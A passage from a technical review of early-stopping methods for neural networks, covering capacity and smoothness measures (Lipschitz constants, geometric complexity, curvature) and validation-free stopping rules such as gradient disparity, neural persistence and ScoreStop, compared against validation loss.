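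The classifier therefore saves some training time, but the evidence that it chooses better networks is weak. Li and colleagues defined the best epoch by validation performance, so their test measures how well a rule predicts the validation curve and leaves out the part of the selection gap that comes from validation noise. The sample is also narrow, since 38 of the 40 histories come from three papers on adversarial training, in which a network learns from images deliberately altered to fool it. Most of the histories lasted about 200 epochs, so little of the run was left by the time a patience above 80 ran out, which explains why such a patience found nearly every best epoch.

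## Measurements of capacity and smoothness

The formulas for capacity and smoothness in linear models don't carry over to deep networks, so anyone who wants to use either to decide when to stop has to measure it on the checkpoints. Researchers have measured these quantities on many finished networks of different sizes, and there the measures track test error closely. Researchers have measured them less often over the epochs of a single run, and there the measures are much less useful for deciding when to stop.

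### The response to a small change in the input

Let $f(x)$ be the network's raw outputs for an input $x$, one per class, before conversion into probabilities. The Jacobian $\nabla_x f(x)$ lists the rate at which each output changes with each pixel. Its norm $\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small change to $x$. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the largest value of this norm over all inputs, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute it exactly for a deep network.

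Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, therefore measure the factor at the $N$ training examples and take a kind of average, which they call the empirical Lipschitz constant:

$$L = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert\nabla_x f(x_n)\rVert_2^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, take the maximum over the training examples instead, since the true constant is a maximum. This estimate can only be too low, but the gap can be small. In a toy problem with two input dimensions and 45 training points, the estimate was 135.8, and a dense search of the whole input space with a million points gave 144.2.

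The computation required depends on the number of classes, because the Jacobian needs one backward pass per output. Measuring all of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, takes about as many backward passes as ten epochs of training. ImageNet has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and Khromov and Singh estimate that measuring a single checkpoint on all of it takes almost as much computation as the entire training run. They used 200,000 images instead, which in a test on a smaller network underestimated the maximum by about 11%.

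Geometric complexity, which Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, introduced, takes less work. It averages the sum of all the squared slopes over a dataset $D$:

$$\text{GC} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} \lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert_F^2 .$$

The subscript $F$ means that the norm uses every entry of the table, not only the direction of greatest stretch. For a linear model, GC is the sum of the squared weights. For any network, GC lies between $L^2$ and $L^2$ times the number of classes (or the number of inputs, if that is smaller), so in a ten-class problem it is at most ten times $L^2$. Because GC is an average, one large batch gives a good estimate, whereas a maximum can depend on one unusual image.

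Monitoring GC on a batch after each epoch is practical, but penalizing it at every training step can be too slow. When Dherin and colleagues added GC to the loss of a ResNet-18, training slowed so much that they had to end the runs before test accuracy peaked.

### A bound from the weights alone

There is also an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant that requires no data. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_\ell$, which can stretch a change by at most $\lVert W_\ell\rVert_2$, and the usual units between the layers never stretch it further. So the whole network stretches a change by at most

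$$\lVert W_1\rVert_2 \times \lVert W_2\rVert_2 \times \cdots \times \lVert W_K\rVert_2 .$$

The bound takes little computation, since it needs only the largest factor by which each matrix stretches a vector. But it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first of two layers multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. The two layers together leave every input unchanged, but the bound is 100.

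This error compounds with depth. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found that the bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest slope at the training images. Overestimating by a factor of 6.3 in each of 50 layers is enough to produce that gap. In their fitted trends, the bound also grows about twentyfold between epochs 60 and 90, while the largest measured slope grows by about a fifth. Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite bound of this kind.

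A balance rule that used this product as its capacity penalty would therefore respond mostly to the looseness of the bound.

### Curvature of the loss

Sharpness describes how quickly the training loss rises when the *weights* change, with the data fixed. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, but one can estimate the trace without writing the matrix down:

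$$\text{tr}(H) \approx \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} v_i^\top H v_i ,$$

where each $v_i$ is a vector of random $+1$s and $-1$s. Each term takes a little more work than two gradient computations. Gamba and colleagues used 100 vectors, which over the full training set amounts to at least 200 epochs' worth of gradients, so a stopping rule would have to use a small batch.

One defect of curvature, which the Lipschitz constant does not share, is that it can change during training while the network's predictions stay the same. For example, a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ can be trained with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Any pair with $ab = 1$ is a perfect solution, and the trace of the Hessian there, which measures the curvature, is $a^2 + b^2$. The trace is 2 when $a = b = 1$ and about 100 when $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, although both networks compute the same function.

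Sharpness also depends on the optimizer. Near a minimum, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum along a direction of curvature $h$ by $1 - \eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the distance grows with every step, so plain gradient descent can't settle there. This limit is 200 for a step size of 0.01 and 20 for a step size of 0.1. A sharpness threshold that suits one step size may therefore never be reached with another.

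### Wider networks: roughness peaks where test error does

Gamba and colleagues trained convolutional networks and ResNet-18s of 64 different widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed and no explicit regularization. As width increased, the empirical Lipschitz constant rose until the network was just large enough to classify every training image correctly (width 14 for the convolutional networks and width 5 for the ResNets). Beyond that width, both the constant and test error fell. The product bound, the Hessian trace, and the distance of most layers' weights from their starting values peaked at about the same width.

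Khromov and Singh independently found the same pattern. The figures below are the largest slopes in their convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and one run per width. Roughly estimated as the point where the number of weights equals the number of training images, the interpolation threshold lies between widths 11 and 12.

| Width | Largest slope at a training image |
| --- | --- |
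| 5 | 148 |
| 7 | 634 |
| 10 | 756 |
| 20 | 172 |
| 30 | 124 |
| 40 | 106 |

Dherin and colleagues obtained a similar curve for geometric complexity in ResNet-18s. When they plotted test loss against complexity instead of width, the double descent became a noisy U-shaped curve. The number of weights keeps increasing through both descents, so these measures describe trained networks much better than size does.

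If roughness peaks where test error is worst, a rule that stops training at peak roughness would choose a bad point. But these peaks appear across a series of trained networks, whereas a stopping rule compares epochs of one network.

### Longer training: the output only gets rougher

Gamba and colleagues also measured the Lipschitz constant at 72 checkpoints of each run. It starts near zero, because the initial weights are small and the network's output barely depends on its input. It then increases throughout training at every width. The widths differ in how fast it increases and in what test error does meanwhile:

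- Networks much narrower than the threshold never fit all the labels. Their training error, test error and Lipschitz constant soon level off and stay put.
- Networks near the threshold fit the labels slowly. After about epoch 100 in the convolutional networks, the constant creeps upward while test error rises, and they finish with the worst values of both.
- Wide networks fit the labels quickly. Their constant roughly levels off at a lower value once training error reaches zero, and during this stage test error rises and then falls again.

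In all three cases, the constant grows steeply early in training while test error falls rapidly. An increase in roughness alone therefore doesn't show whether the network is learning the task or memorizing.

Khromov and Singh followed a small fully connected network for much longer, on a dataset of 4,000 synthetic examples. One run gave these values for the largest slope:

| Epoch | Largest slope at a training example |
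| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 |
| 2,000 | 3.76 |
| 5,000 | 7.97 |
| 10,000 | 9.93 |
| 50,000 | 19.39 |

From about epoch 2,500, the slope grows roughly as $t^{0.46}$, so each doubling of the training time increases it by about 38%. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the exponent was 0.29. The slope also grows with squared error, so the tendency of cross-entropy to keep increasing the weights indefinitely can't be the whole explanation.

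The Lipschitz constant has no peak here, so a rule that stops at its peak would always select the last checkpoint, which is about the worst choice for a network near the interpolation threshold.

A plateau rule would eventually stop training, but under the power law the stopping point depends mostly on the tolerance the user chooses and little on the network. At epoch $t$, a quantity proportional to $t^{0.46}$ grows by a fraction of about $0.46/t$ per epoch. A rule that waits until growth over 100 epochs is below 1% therefore stops around epoch 4,600, while a tolerance of 0.1% moves the stop to around epoch 46,000.

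A plateau rule looks somewhat better in Gamba and colleagues' noisy runs. In the narrow networks, it would save training time and lose almost nothing. In networks near the threshold, a rule that tolerates slow growth might stop around the change of pace at epoch 100, about when test error begins to rise. But in the wide networks, the constant levels off at interpolation, close to the peak of test error between the two descents. A plateau rule with short patience would stop there, as it did in the linear example with two features.

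Gamba and colleagues suggest that the constant's growth rate may be more informative than its level, since the rate correlates with epoch-wise double descent. They leave this to future work.

### The peak that does appear over epochs

An earlier study from the same group seems to contradict all this. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. In networks wider than 15, the interpolation threshold in this setup, their measure of roughness underwent epoch-wise double descent along with test error. In narrower networks, neither fell again during training. ResNet-18s trained with a different optimizer, batch normalization and randomly shifted and flipped images showed the same trends.

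The difference is in what they measured. The 2022 study uses the input gradient of the *loss*, and the 2023 study uses that of the network's *output*. For a two-class network that gives the correct class a probability $p$, the chain rule links them:

$$\lVert\nabla_x\,\text{loss}\rVert = (1 - p)\,\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert .$$

The second factor grows throughout training. The first goes to zero as the network becomes sure of its training labels. Some invented figures, for a network that treats all its training examples alike, show what the product does:

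| Epoch | Output gradient | $1-p$ | Loss gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 25 | 0.001 | 0.025 |

The loss gradient peaks when the network is already steep but has not finished fitting its labels. If some labels are wrong, memorizing them does the most damage at roughly the same time, which would explain why the loss gradient and test error peak together. If a network never fits its labels, $1-p$ stays well above zero, so the loss gradient need not fall.

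For a peak rule this is the worst possible arrangement. In wide networks with noisy labels, the loss gradient does have a maximum, and stopping there returns a checkpoint near the top of the hump in test error. With clean labels the arithmetic still predicts a peak, since the network still becomes confident, but test error may have no hump at all, and the rule would then stop a run that was still improving. (The statistical complexity that Baygorrea and Gomes track must peak for a similar reason, though not necessarily at the same epoch.)

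One could instead treat the peak as a signal to keep training, because the second descent comes after it. That helps only if the second dip is lower than the first, and the loss gradient doesn't show whether it is.

Curvature probably changes similarly over epochs. For the same two-class network, the main part of the Hessian trace is the average of $p(1-p)$ times the squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network gives both classes equal probability and 0.001 when it gives one class a probability of 99.9%. The trace should therefore also fall once the network is confident, regardless of test error. Gamba and colleagues measured curvature only at the end of training, for networks of different widths, so this remains a prediction.

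### Smooth around the wrong answer

Gamba and colleagues (2022) tested the intuition that memorizing a wrong label makes a network less smooth around that image. For each training image, they made a series of copies with more and more fine detail removed, and averaged the loss gradient along the path from the original through its copies. They did this separately for correctly and wrongly labeled images.

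The intuition held at the interpolation threshold, where the loss was steep around the training images, especially the mislabeled ones. But the widest networks were smooth around both correctly labeled and mislabeled images. They confidently gave the wrong label to mislabeled images and to altered copies of them. A wide network can fit a wrong label by predicting it everywhere around the image, which leaves no spike for a smoothness measure to detect.

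Two further experiments show that a network can be smooth without generalizing well. In the first, Gamba and colleagues corrupted 80% of the labels in 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes and left the other classes unchanged. Wide networks fitted both groups smoothly. As width increased, test error showed double descent on the clean classes but no second descent on the corrupted ones. In the second, they trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with all labels corrupted. Roughness again peaked near the interpolation threshold and fell beyond it, while accuracy stayed close to chance.

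A smoothness measure computed on the training images thus describes how the network has fitted its labels but gives no information about whether the labels are right. Validation loss does give that information if the validation labels are reliable.

### Noisier labels, a lower best complexity

Even if smoothness can't detect wrong labels, a fixed limit on complexity might still stop training before the network memorizes them. Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 25% of the labels changed, and measured geometric complexity at the step where test accuracy was highest. The more labels they had changed, the lower the complexity at that step, and a six-layer network on MNIST behaved the same way. This suggests that the limit would have to be lower when more labels are wrong.

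Dherin and colleagues interpret this as label noise acting as a regularizer, pushing the network toward simpler functions during training. Timing is probably part of the explanation too, because with more wrong labels, test accuracy tends to peak earlier, before the network starts memorizing, and complexity is lower earlier in training. Their measurements can't separate the two explanations because they compare networks at different moments of training.

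No single limit fits every dataset. A limit tuned on clean labels would let a network train too long on noisy ones, and someone who doesn't know the noise level wouldn't know how far to lower the limit. The 1993 criterion for linear models also depends on the noise level.

At the end of training the relationship is different. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of 15 widths on CIFAR-10, shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels. For a given width, the largest slope first rose as they shuffled more labels, because the network had to bend more to fit them. Past a certain noise level it fell, since the network could no longer memorize the labels and learned a flatter function. This turning point came at a higher noise level for wider networks. In the extreme case, where the labels are pure noise and the network can't store them, the loss is lowest when the network gives the same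 output for every input, which makes its Lipschitz constant zero. So a low final value may mean that the labels are clean or that they are too noisy to fit.

### Ranking finished networks and ranking epochs

Much of the optimism about capacity measures comes from studies of which measure best predicts generalization across many networks. The largest early one is *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), by Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different widths, depths, step sizes, batch sizes and other settings, and computed more than 40 measures for each. They scored each measure by how often, in a pair of networks, the one with the higher measured complexity also had the larger gap between training and test performance. According to Dherin and colleagues' summary of the result, flatness (low sharpness)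 had the strongest positive connection with generalization.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that an average over thousands of pairs can hide systematic failures. They instead evaluated each measure in its worst setting, for instance when only the width changes on one dataset, and found that measures that did well on average still failed in some settings. Someone deciding when to stop training has one network, one dataset and one set of training choices, so worst-case reliability matters more to them than the average.

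In Gamba and colleagues' experiments, networks wider than the threshold were smoother, even with 20% wrong labels. However, *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) reports evidence that label noise can reverse the usual relationship between size and complexity, so that larger networks learn less smooth functions. This evidence is indirect, because the paper infers complexity from how far the first layer's bias terms (the constants added to each unit's input) move during training. Still, it suggests that a ranking from clean data may not hold on noisy data.

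Even a perfectly reliable ranking of finished networks would not supply a stopping rule. Jiang and colleagues trained every network to the same cross-entropy on the training data, a sensible control that ensured differences in test performance could not come from differences in fit. Within a single run, however, fit changes. At initialization, geometric complexity is close to zero and accuracy is at chance. Preferring the simpler network is good advice when two networks have fitted the data equally well, but within a run it would favor epoch 0 over epoch 50.

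Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet-18s to zero training loss with different step sizes and batch sizes. Larger steps and smaller batches led to lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy, so it would be reasonable to choose the finished network with the lowest complexity. The same rule can't choose a stopping point within a run, because the network becomes more complex as it learns.

Scoring a measure by its rank correlation with test error breaks down within a single run. Suppose that test error at five checkpoints is 90%, 30%, 20%, 25% and 35%, and that complexity rises at every checkpoint. Among the ten pairs, the more complex checkpoint has the higher test error in four and the lower test error in six. The rank correlation is $(4-6)/10 = -0.2$, which suggests that complexity is mildly beneficial, even though test error rises with every increase in complexity after the third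 checkpoint. The epoch number would get the same score, because any measure that only rises ranks the checkpoints in the order they were reached.

This applies directly to the Lipschitz constant of a network's output. Ranking epochs by this constant gives no information beyond the epoch number, so it can help decide when to stop only through its size or growth rate, weighed against the training loss. A balance rule does this, but it needs a weight for complexity. The studies of finished networks don't supply one, because they hold the training loss fixed and so don't need to determine how much extra complexity a given improvement in fit is worth.

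## Rules without held-out data, tested against validation loss

The most direct test of a rule that uses no held-out data is to train networks, let the rule and validation loss each choose a stopping point, and compare the results on test data. Researchers have done this since 2017, mostly with small networks. Their rules use the gradients, the weights, or how well the neighbors of each training example predict its label, and only neural persistence began as a capacity measure. The Rademacher rules for linear models and Label Wave, a rule for training sets with wrong labels, also need no held-out data.

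### Better timing or more data?

A rule that uses no held-out data may beat validation loss because it stops at a better moment, or only because it trains on more data. It takes three runs to tell these explanations apart:

1. Hold out 20% of the data and stop by validation loss.
2. Train again on all the data, for as many epochs as the first run took to reach its best checkpoint.
3. Train on all the data and stop by the new rule.

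Suppose test accuracy is 80.0% with ordinary validation, 81.2% after retraining on all the data to the stopping point validation chose, and 81.5% with the new rule. The new rule beats ordinary validation by 1.5 points, but 1.2 of them come from the extra data, which retraining also provides. The other 0.3 come from better timing. A fourth run, on all the data to the last planned epoch, would show whether stopping early helped at all.

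Most published trials leave out the retraining run. The size of the validation set can also bias a comparison, as can the new rule's settings, which its inventors may have chosen after seeing test results.

### Gradients no larger than their noise

The evidence criterion of Mahsereci and colleagues stops a run once the gradient is no larger than its sampling noise, that is, the amount by which it would typically differ on another training set of the same size. For each of the network's $D$ weights, let $g_k$ be the average gradient over the $M$ training examples and $v_k$ the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. The criterion ends training when

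$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{g_k^2}{v_k/M} \;<\; 1 .$$

Each term is the square of an average gradient divided by the sampling variance of that average. If single-example gradients have a standard deviation of 2 and there are 100 examples, the average gradient has a standard error of 0.2. An average gradient of 0.5 then adds 6.25 to the sum, and one of 0.1 adds 0.25.

This is a plateau rule with a signal-to-noise ratio in place of capacity. The theory fixes the threshold at 1, so it needs no tuning on held-out data, and estimating the variances makes a backward pass take only about 1.25 times as much computation. But the user still has to choose how to smooth the ratio and how to group the parameters. With small batches of $m$ examples, $m$ replaces $M$ in the formula, and a batch gradient always contains sampling noise, so even at the exact minimum of the training loss the average ratio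 falls only to $1 - m/M$, or 0.997 for batches of 128 from 50,000 images. Distinguishing 0.997 from 1 takes heavy smoothing, and Mahsereci and colleagues use a running average. They also compute the ratio separately for each layer's weights and biases, because these converge at different speeds.

They tried the criterion on three real datasets, each time returning the validation examples to training:

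- **Breast cancer cells.** A linear classifier with 496 features had 200 examples to learn from. The validation rule held out 60 of them, and its validation loss fell throughout the run, so it never found a stopping point. The criterion stopped somewhat away from the best point, but the test loss there was lower than any that the model trained on 140 examples reached.
- **MNIST.** A network with 12 million weights had a validation set of 10,000 images, which located the best stopping point almost exactly. When every step used the whole training set, the criterion stopped too early and had a test loss of 0.120, against 0.091 for validation. With batches of 128, it did as well as validation or better at all three step sizes.
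- **SECTOR.** The task is to sort companies' web pages into 105 industries, with 6,412 training examples, of which validation held out 1,282. Test loss flattened out and never rose, in both a linear model and a small network. The criterion stopped as the curve began to flatten, and still beat validation.

On SECTOR there was no overfitting to prevent, so the criterion's advantage must have come from training on 25% more examples. Training on all the data without early stopping would probably have done at least as well.

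The linear model with a single direction helps to explain why the criterion tends to stop early. On average, the ratio at time $t$ is $(1 + \text{SNR})\,e^{-2st}$, which falls below 1 at

$$t = \frac{\ln(1 + \text{SNR})}{2s} ,$$

exactly half the best stopping time. In the strong direction of the earlier example, the criterion stops at $t \approx 1.6$ instead of 3.3, and the error is 0.064 instead of 0.038. At that moment, the signal still to be learned is about as large as the noise that a fully trained model would have fitted.

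Mahsereci and colleagues point out that the criterion also assumes that training passes through a better point than the one where it ends. When they started a synthetic problem from weights for which this was false, the criterion stopped too soon and the model underfitted. Amari and colleagues argue geometrically that the assumption is false for about half of all runs when data is plentiful.

Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021) argue in *Channel-Wise Early Stopping without a Validation Set via NNK Polytope Interpolation* that the criterion needs tuning to stop reliably and does not work with optimizers that use momentum, which most practitioners prefer.

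### Batches that pull in different directions

Gradient disparity, which Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, proposed, measures how far apart the gradients of two training batches are. Suppose that the optimizer takes a step of size $\gamma$ on batch 1. The loss on batch 2 will then usually be higher than if the step had used batch 2 itself. To first order, the difference is $\gamma\, g_2 \cdot (g_2 - g_1)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two gradients. Adding the same penalty with the batches swapped gives

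$$\gamma\, \lVert g_1 - g_2 \rVert^2 .$$

A large disparity therefore means that the network is learning things about one batch that do not carry over to another. On average, the squared distance equals twice the sum of the variances $v_k$ divided by the batch size, so disparity measures the noise that appears in the evidence criterion's formula but not the size of the gradient.

To measure gradient disparity, Forouzesh and Thiran draw five batches, compute the gradient of each and average the distances between all pairs. Because gradients shrink as the training loss falls, they first rescale the losses within each batch. They tried three ways of rescaling on a subset of CIFAR-10, and the one they chose had the highest correlation with test loss, 0.91 against 0.88 and 0.79 for the others. They stop training once disparity has risen in five epochs. One version of the rule requires those epochs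 to be consecutive.

Their main trial used MRNet, a small collection of knee scans, and compared disparity with five-fold cross-validation. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen scan with the injury ranks above one without it:

| Task | Cross-validation, five rises in total | Disparity, five rises in total | Cross-validation, five in a row | Disparity, five in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
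| Any abnormality | 71.0% | 72.7% | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| Ligament tear | 79.8% | 81.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Meniscus tear | 73.5% | 74.1% | 72.1% | 73.8% |

Disparity did better in every comparison, by 0.6 to 2.2 points, and took one training run instead of five. But stopping after five rises in total rather than five in a row changed the score by as much as 16 points, so the patience setting mattered far more than the choice of signal. Waiting for five in a row also raised the test loss on all three tasks but improved the AUC on two.

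Forouzesh and Thiran handled this sensitivity well by averaging the results over 20 versions of the patience rule. In seven settings with little or noisy data, disparity gave test accuracy similar to or higher than that of cross-validation, and its results varied less from one version to the next.

They are also the only ones here to report the retraining run, in two experiments with 50% random labels. On the full MNIST dataset, the methods tied: cross-validation reached 97.28% accuracy, retraining on all the data for the same number of epochs reached 97.31%, and disparity reached 97.32%. On 1,280 images from CIFAR-100, the three figures were 1.6%, 1.7% and 3.7%. Extra data explains almost none of disparity's lead there, so it must have chosen a better stopping point, but all three networks were too inaccurate to be useful, since guessing would have scored 1%.

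In the same paper, with half of MNIST's labels random, the evidence criterion reached a test loss of 0.86, better than not stopping early (0.91), disparity (1.08) or cross-validation (1.09). Cross-validation did better than not stopping early on test error, however, at 17.9% against 25.7%. Across all their settings, Forouzesh and Thiran found that only disparity and the closely related variance of the gradients consistently beat cross-validation. They also found that the evidence criterion did not correctly reflect how many labels were wrong.

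### Signals in the weights

Neural persistence needs no data at all, only the weights. Rieck and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Divide the absolute value of every weight by the largest in the network.
2. In each layer, start with all units unconnected and add the connections one at a time, strongest first.
3. Whenever a connection joins two groups of units that were separate until then, record 1 minus its scaled weight.
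4. Take the square root of the sum of the squared records, divide it by the largest value possible for that layer, and average over the layers.

The result is high when a few strong connections stand out among many weak ones. Unlike the length of the weight vector, it doesn't change when all the weights are multiplied by the same constant. Rieck and colleagues also tried a plateau rule based on the length, and it never stopped a run. That agrees with the linear model, where the length keeps growing until training has converged.

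The main comparison used 100 training runs of a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each rule's stopping point in those runs was calculated for 625 combinations of patience and burn-in, the number of epochs before a rule takes effect. On average, neural persistence stopped half an epoch earlier than validation loss, and accuracy was 0.08 percentage points lower. In about half of the combinations, burn-in and patience together exceed the length of the run, so neither rule can stop it and the difference is zero. The average difference in stopping time over the other combinations must therefore be about twice as large, or roughly one epoch.

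Neither rule trained on the validation data here, so this trial isolates timing, and on timing the two signals nearly tie. The tie did not extend to every dataset:

- On IMDB, a set of film reviews, persistence stopped up to two epochs earlier, and accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points in its favor. One combination, with a patience of one check and no burn-in, lost 21 points, and Rieck and colleagues left it out of their plot.
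- On CIFAR-10, some combinations gained almost 10 points over validation loss, while others trained for up to 15 epochs longer, out of 80. Persistence crept upward in some runs without a clear maximum. Rieck and colleagues suspect that the rule is unreliable when a network can't learn the task well, as fully connected networks can't on CIFAR-10.
- In a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, stopping by persistence cost up to 4 points of accuracy and never gained any.

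Only the moment when neural persistence stops growing is informative. Its level is a poor indicator of network quality. Among networks that finished with values between 0.90 and 0.95, validation accuracy ranged from 9.8% to 86.3%.

In a separate experiment, Rieck and colleagues added the validation data, 20% of the total, back to the training set and shrank the datasets. With little data, persistence stopped later than validation loss and was slightly more accurate. But a simple patience rule on the *training* loss matched persistence with less training on all but the smallest datasets. So most of the advantage over validation loss came from the extra examples and longer training, and the topology added little.

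Another signal is the first digit of each weight. In many natural collections of numbers, such as the populations of countries, the leading digit is $d$ with probability $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$, which gives 30% ones and under 5% nines. This is Benford's law. *Rethinking Neural Networks With Benford's Law* (Sahu, Java and colleagues, 2021) computes the correlation between the share of a network's weights that start with each digit and the share Benford's law predicts. It uses a peak rule with patience, stopping training when the correlation has not risen for a set number of checks, 15 by default.

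They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network built to overfit, and trained 100 networks for each setting. The comparison is unusually informative because they varied the size of the validation set, using validation accuracy as the competing signal:

| Images held out, of 50,000 | Mean test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (Benford rule) | 59.0% |
| 5 | 53.9% |
| 80 | 57.4% |
| 1,255 | 58.0% |
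| 5,000 | 57.9% |
| 10,000 | 57.6% |
| 20,000 | 55.5% |

The Benford rule beat the best validation set by 0.93 points, about four times the standard error of the difference. Extra training data can explain only part of that gain. Accuracy fell by about 0.2 points per 1,000 images between 10,000 and 20,000 held-out images, so training on the 1,255 images held out at the best setting should add at most a quarter of a point. The rest of the gain seems to come from better timing, at least compared with validation accuracy and an ordinary patience rule. Sahu and colleagues did not compare the rule with validation loss in this experiment.

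This result is hard to build on. An untrained 152-layer network already has a correlation above 0.99 with Benford's law, so the rule depends on tiny changes near the maximum correlation, and nobody has explained why those changes should follow generalization. When Sahu and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a much larger network that never clearly overfitted, the correlation oscillated. Their evidence that the rule works comes from a network with 59% accuracy on a dataset where the ResNet-18s of Berta and colleagues reached 95%.

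### Neighbors in place of a validation set

Bonet and colleagues try to recover a validation error from the training data itself. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier consists of several channels, each of which responds to its own kind of pattern. For each channel, their method does the following:

1. Describe every training image by that channel's output.
2. For each image, find the 15 most similar other images, and drop those that lie in nearly the same direction as a closer one.
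3. Predict the image's label from the labels of the remaining neighbors, weighted by similarity.
4. Record the share of wrong predictions over all training images.

The method freezes a channel's weights when that channel's error has not improved for a set number of checks. Training ends when every channel is frozen, and the user keeps the weights from the last time any channel reached a new minimum error. This is the standard patience procedure, applied to each channel separately using an estimate of classification error, and it uses no capacity measure.

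This "leave-one-out" method leaves an image out only when it looks up the image's neighbors. The network has already trained on that image and its label, which may have pulled the image toward others of the same class. True leave-one-out, as Patil and colleagues study it for linear models, retrains without the example. The estimate is still useful, because Bonet and colleagues found that in a network without regularization most channels' errors reached their minimum near the minimum of test loss and then rose.

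The experiment was small, separating planes from ships in CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers of five channels each. The validation rule held out 20% of the images. Both it and the neighbor-based rules had a patience of 20 epochs, and each ran with ten initializations. The neighbor-based rules gave higher test accuracy than the validation rule, even with only 1,000 labeled images. The version that treats the whole layer as one block was the most accurate but needed many more epochs. The channel-wise version stopped much sooner, and checking it every tenth epoch brought its running time close to that of ordinary validation.

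The comparison confounds the effect of stopping time with the effect of more data, since the networks stopped by the neighbor-based rules trained on 25% more images and there was no retraining run. Computation is also an obstacle, because the method builds a neighborhood for every training image in every channel at every check. This is manageable with five channels, but the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has 512.

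### ScoreStop: a noise test that keeps the held-out data

The newest rule of this kind, *ScoreStop* (Hines and Hines, June 2026), still needs a validation set. Hines and Hines designed it for gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding small decision trees one at a time, each fitted to correct the remaining errors. The number of trees corresponds to training time. Like the evidence criterion, ScoreStop compares an average slope with its noise, but it measures both on held-out examples, whose gradients have not shrunk merely because the model fitted them.

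After fitting the next tree on the training data, the rule asks whether adding it would lower the loss on the $n$ validation examples. For example $i$, let $s_i$ be the change that the tree proposes to the prediction, multiplied by the slope of the loss there. The statistic is

$$T = \frac{n\,\bar{s}^{\,2}}{\overline{s^2}} ,$$

where the bars denote averages over the validation examples. If the model is already the best possible, $T$ behaves like the square of a standard normal variable. Training ends as soon as $T$ falls below a threshold $z^2$, and the user keeps the current model without looking back at earlier ones.

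Hines and Hines recommend a $z$ between 0.05 and 0.1, far below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96, which would stop training much too early. The threshold acts like a patience setting. At $z = 0.05$, a model that has reached its best point has only a 4% chance of stopping in any one round, so it would add about 25 more trees if the rounds were independent.

In simulations with 2,000 training and 500 validation examples, they measured how far each rule's test loss was above that of the true function. The version of ScoreStop shown here, which they call "stabilized", tests the two latest trees together, with $z = 0.1$:

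| Task | ScoreStop | Patience 5 | Patience 20 | Patience 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | 0.0477 | 0.0465 | 0.0473 | 0.0474 |
| Classification | 0.0637 | 0.0615 | 0.0610 | 0.0607 |
| Survival times | 0.0632 | 0.0622 | 0.0617 | 0.0617 |
| Ranking | 0.0152 | 0.0236 | 0.0196 | 0.0167 |

ScoreStop clearly outperforms validation-based stopping only on ranking. The usual validation score for ranking changes only when two items swap places, so it can stay flat while the model improves, and a patience rule then stops training too soon. ScoreStop uses the gradients that train the model, which reflect the improvement. On the other tasks it performs slightly worse but saves a little computation. In the regression task it typically stopped at 59 trees, while a patience of 20 selected the 65-tree model after building 20 more trees.

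The results on real data were less favorable to ScoreStop. On 13 datasets, with $z = 0.05$, a patience of 20 gave a lower test loss than the stabilized version on 11, and even a patience of 5 did better on 9. The largest gap was on a dataset of forest types, where ScoreStop's test loss ended 19% above the lowest in the run, compared with 2% for a patience of 20. ScoreStop also did much worse than patience when each tree made a large correction. Hines and Hines suggest that the test could also apply to neural networks, but they tried it only on boosted trees.

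## Stopping when labels are wrong

On clean data, stopping a little late usually lowers accuracy by a point or two, so most stopping rules perform about equally well. The drop can be much larger when labels are wrong. In the small MNIST network of Baygorrea and Gomes, the last checkpoint's test accuracy is 12 percentage points below the best checkpoint's when 20% of the training labels are wrong, and 66 points below when 80% are. Validation labels usually come from the same source as the training labels and contain the same kinds of mistakes, so a rule that finds the right epoch without trustworthy labels would be very useful here.

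### Why the pattern comes first

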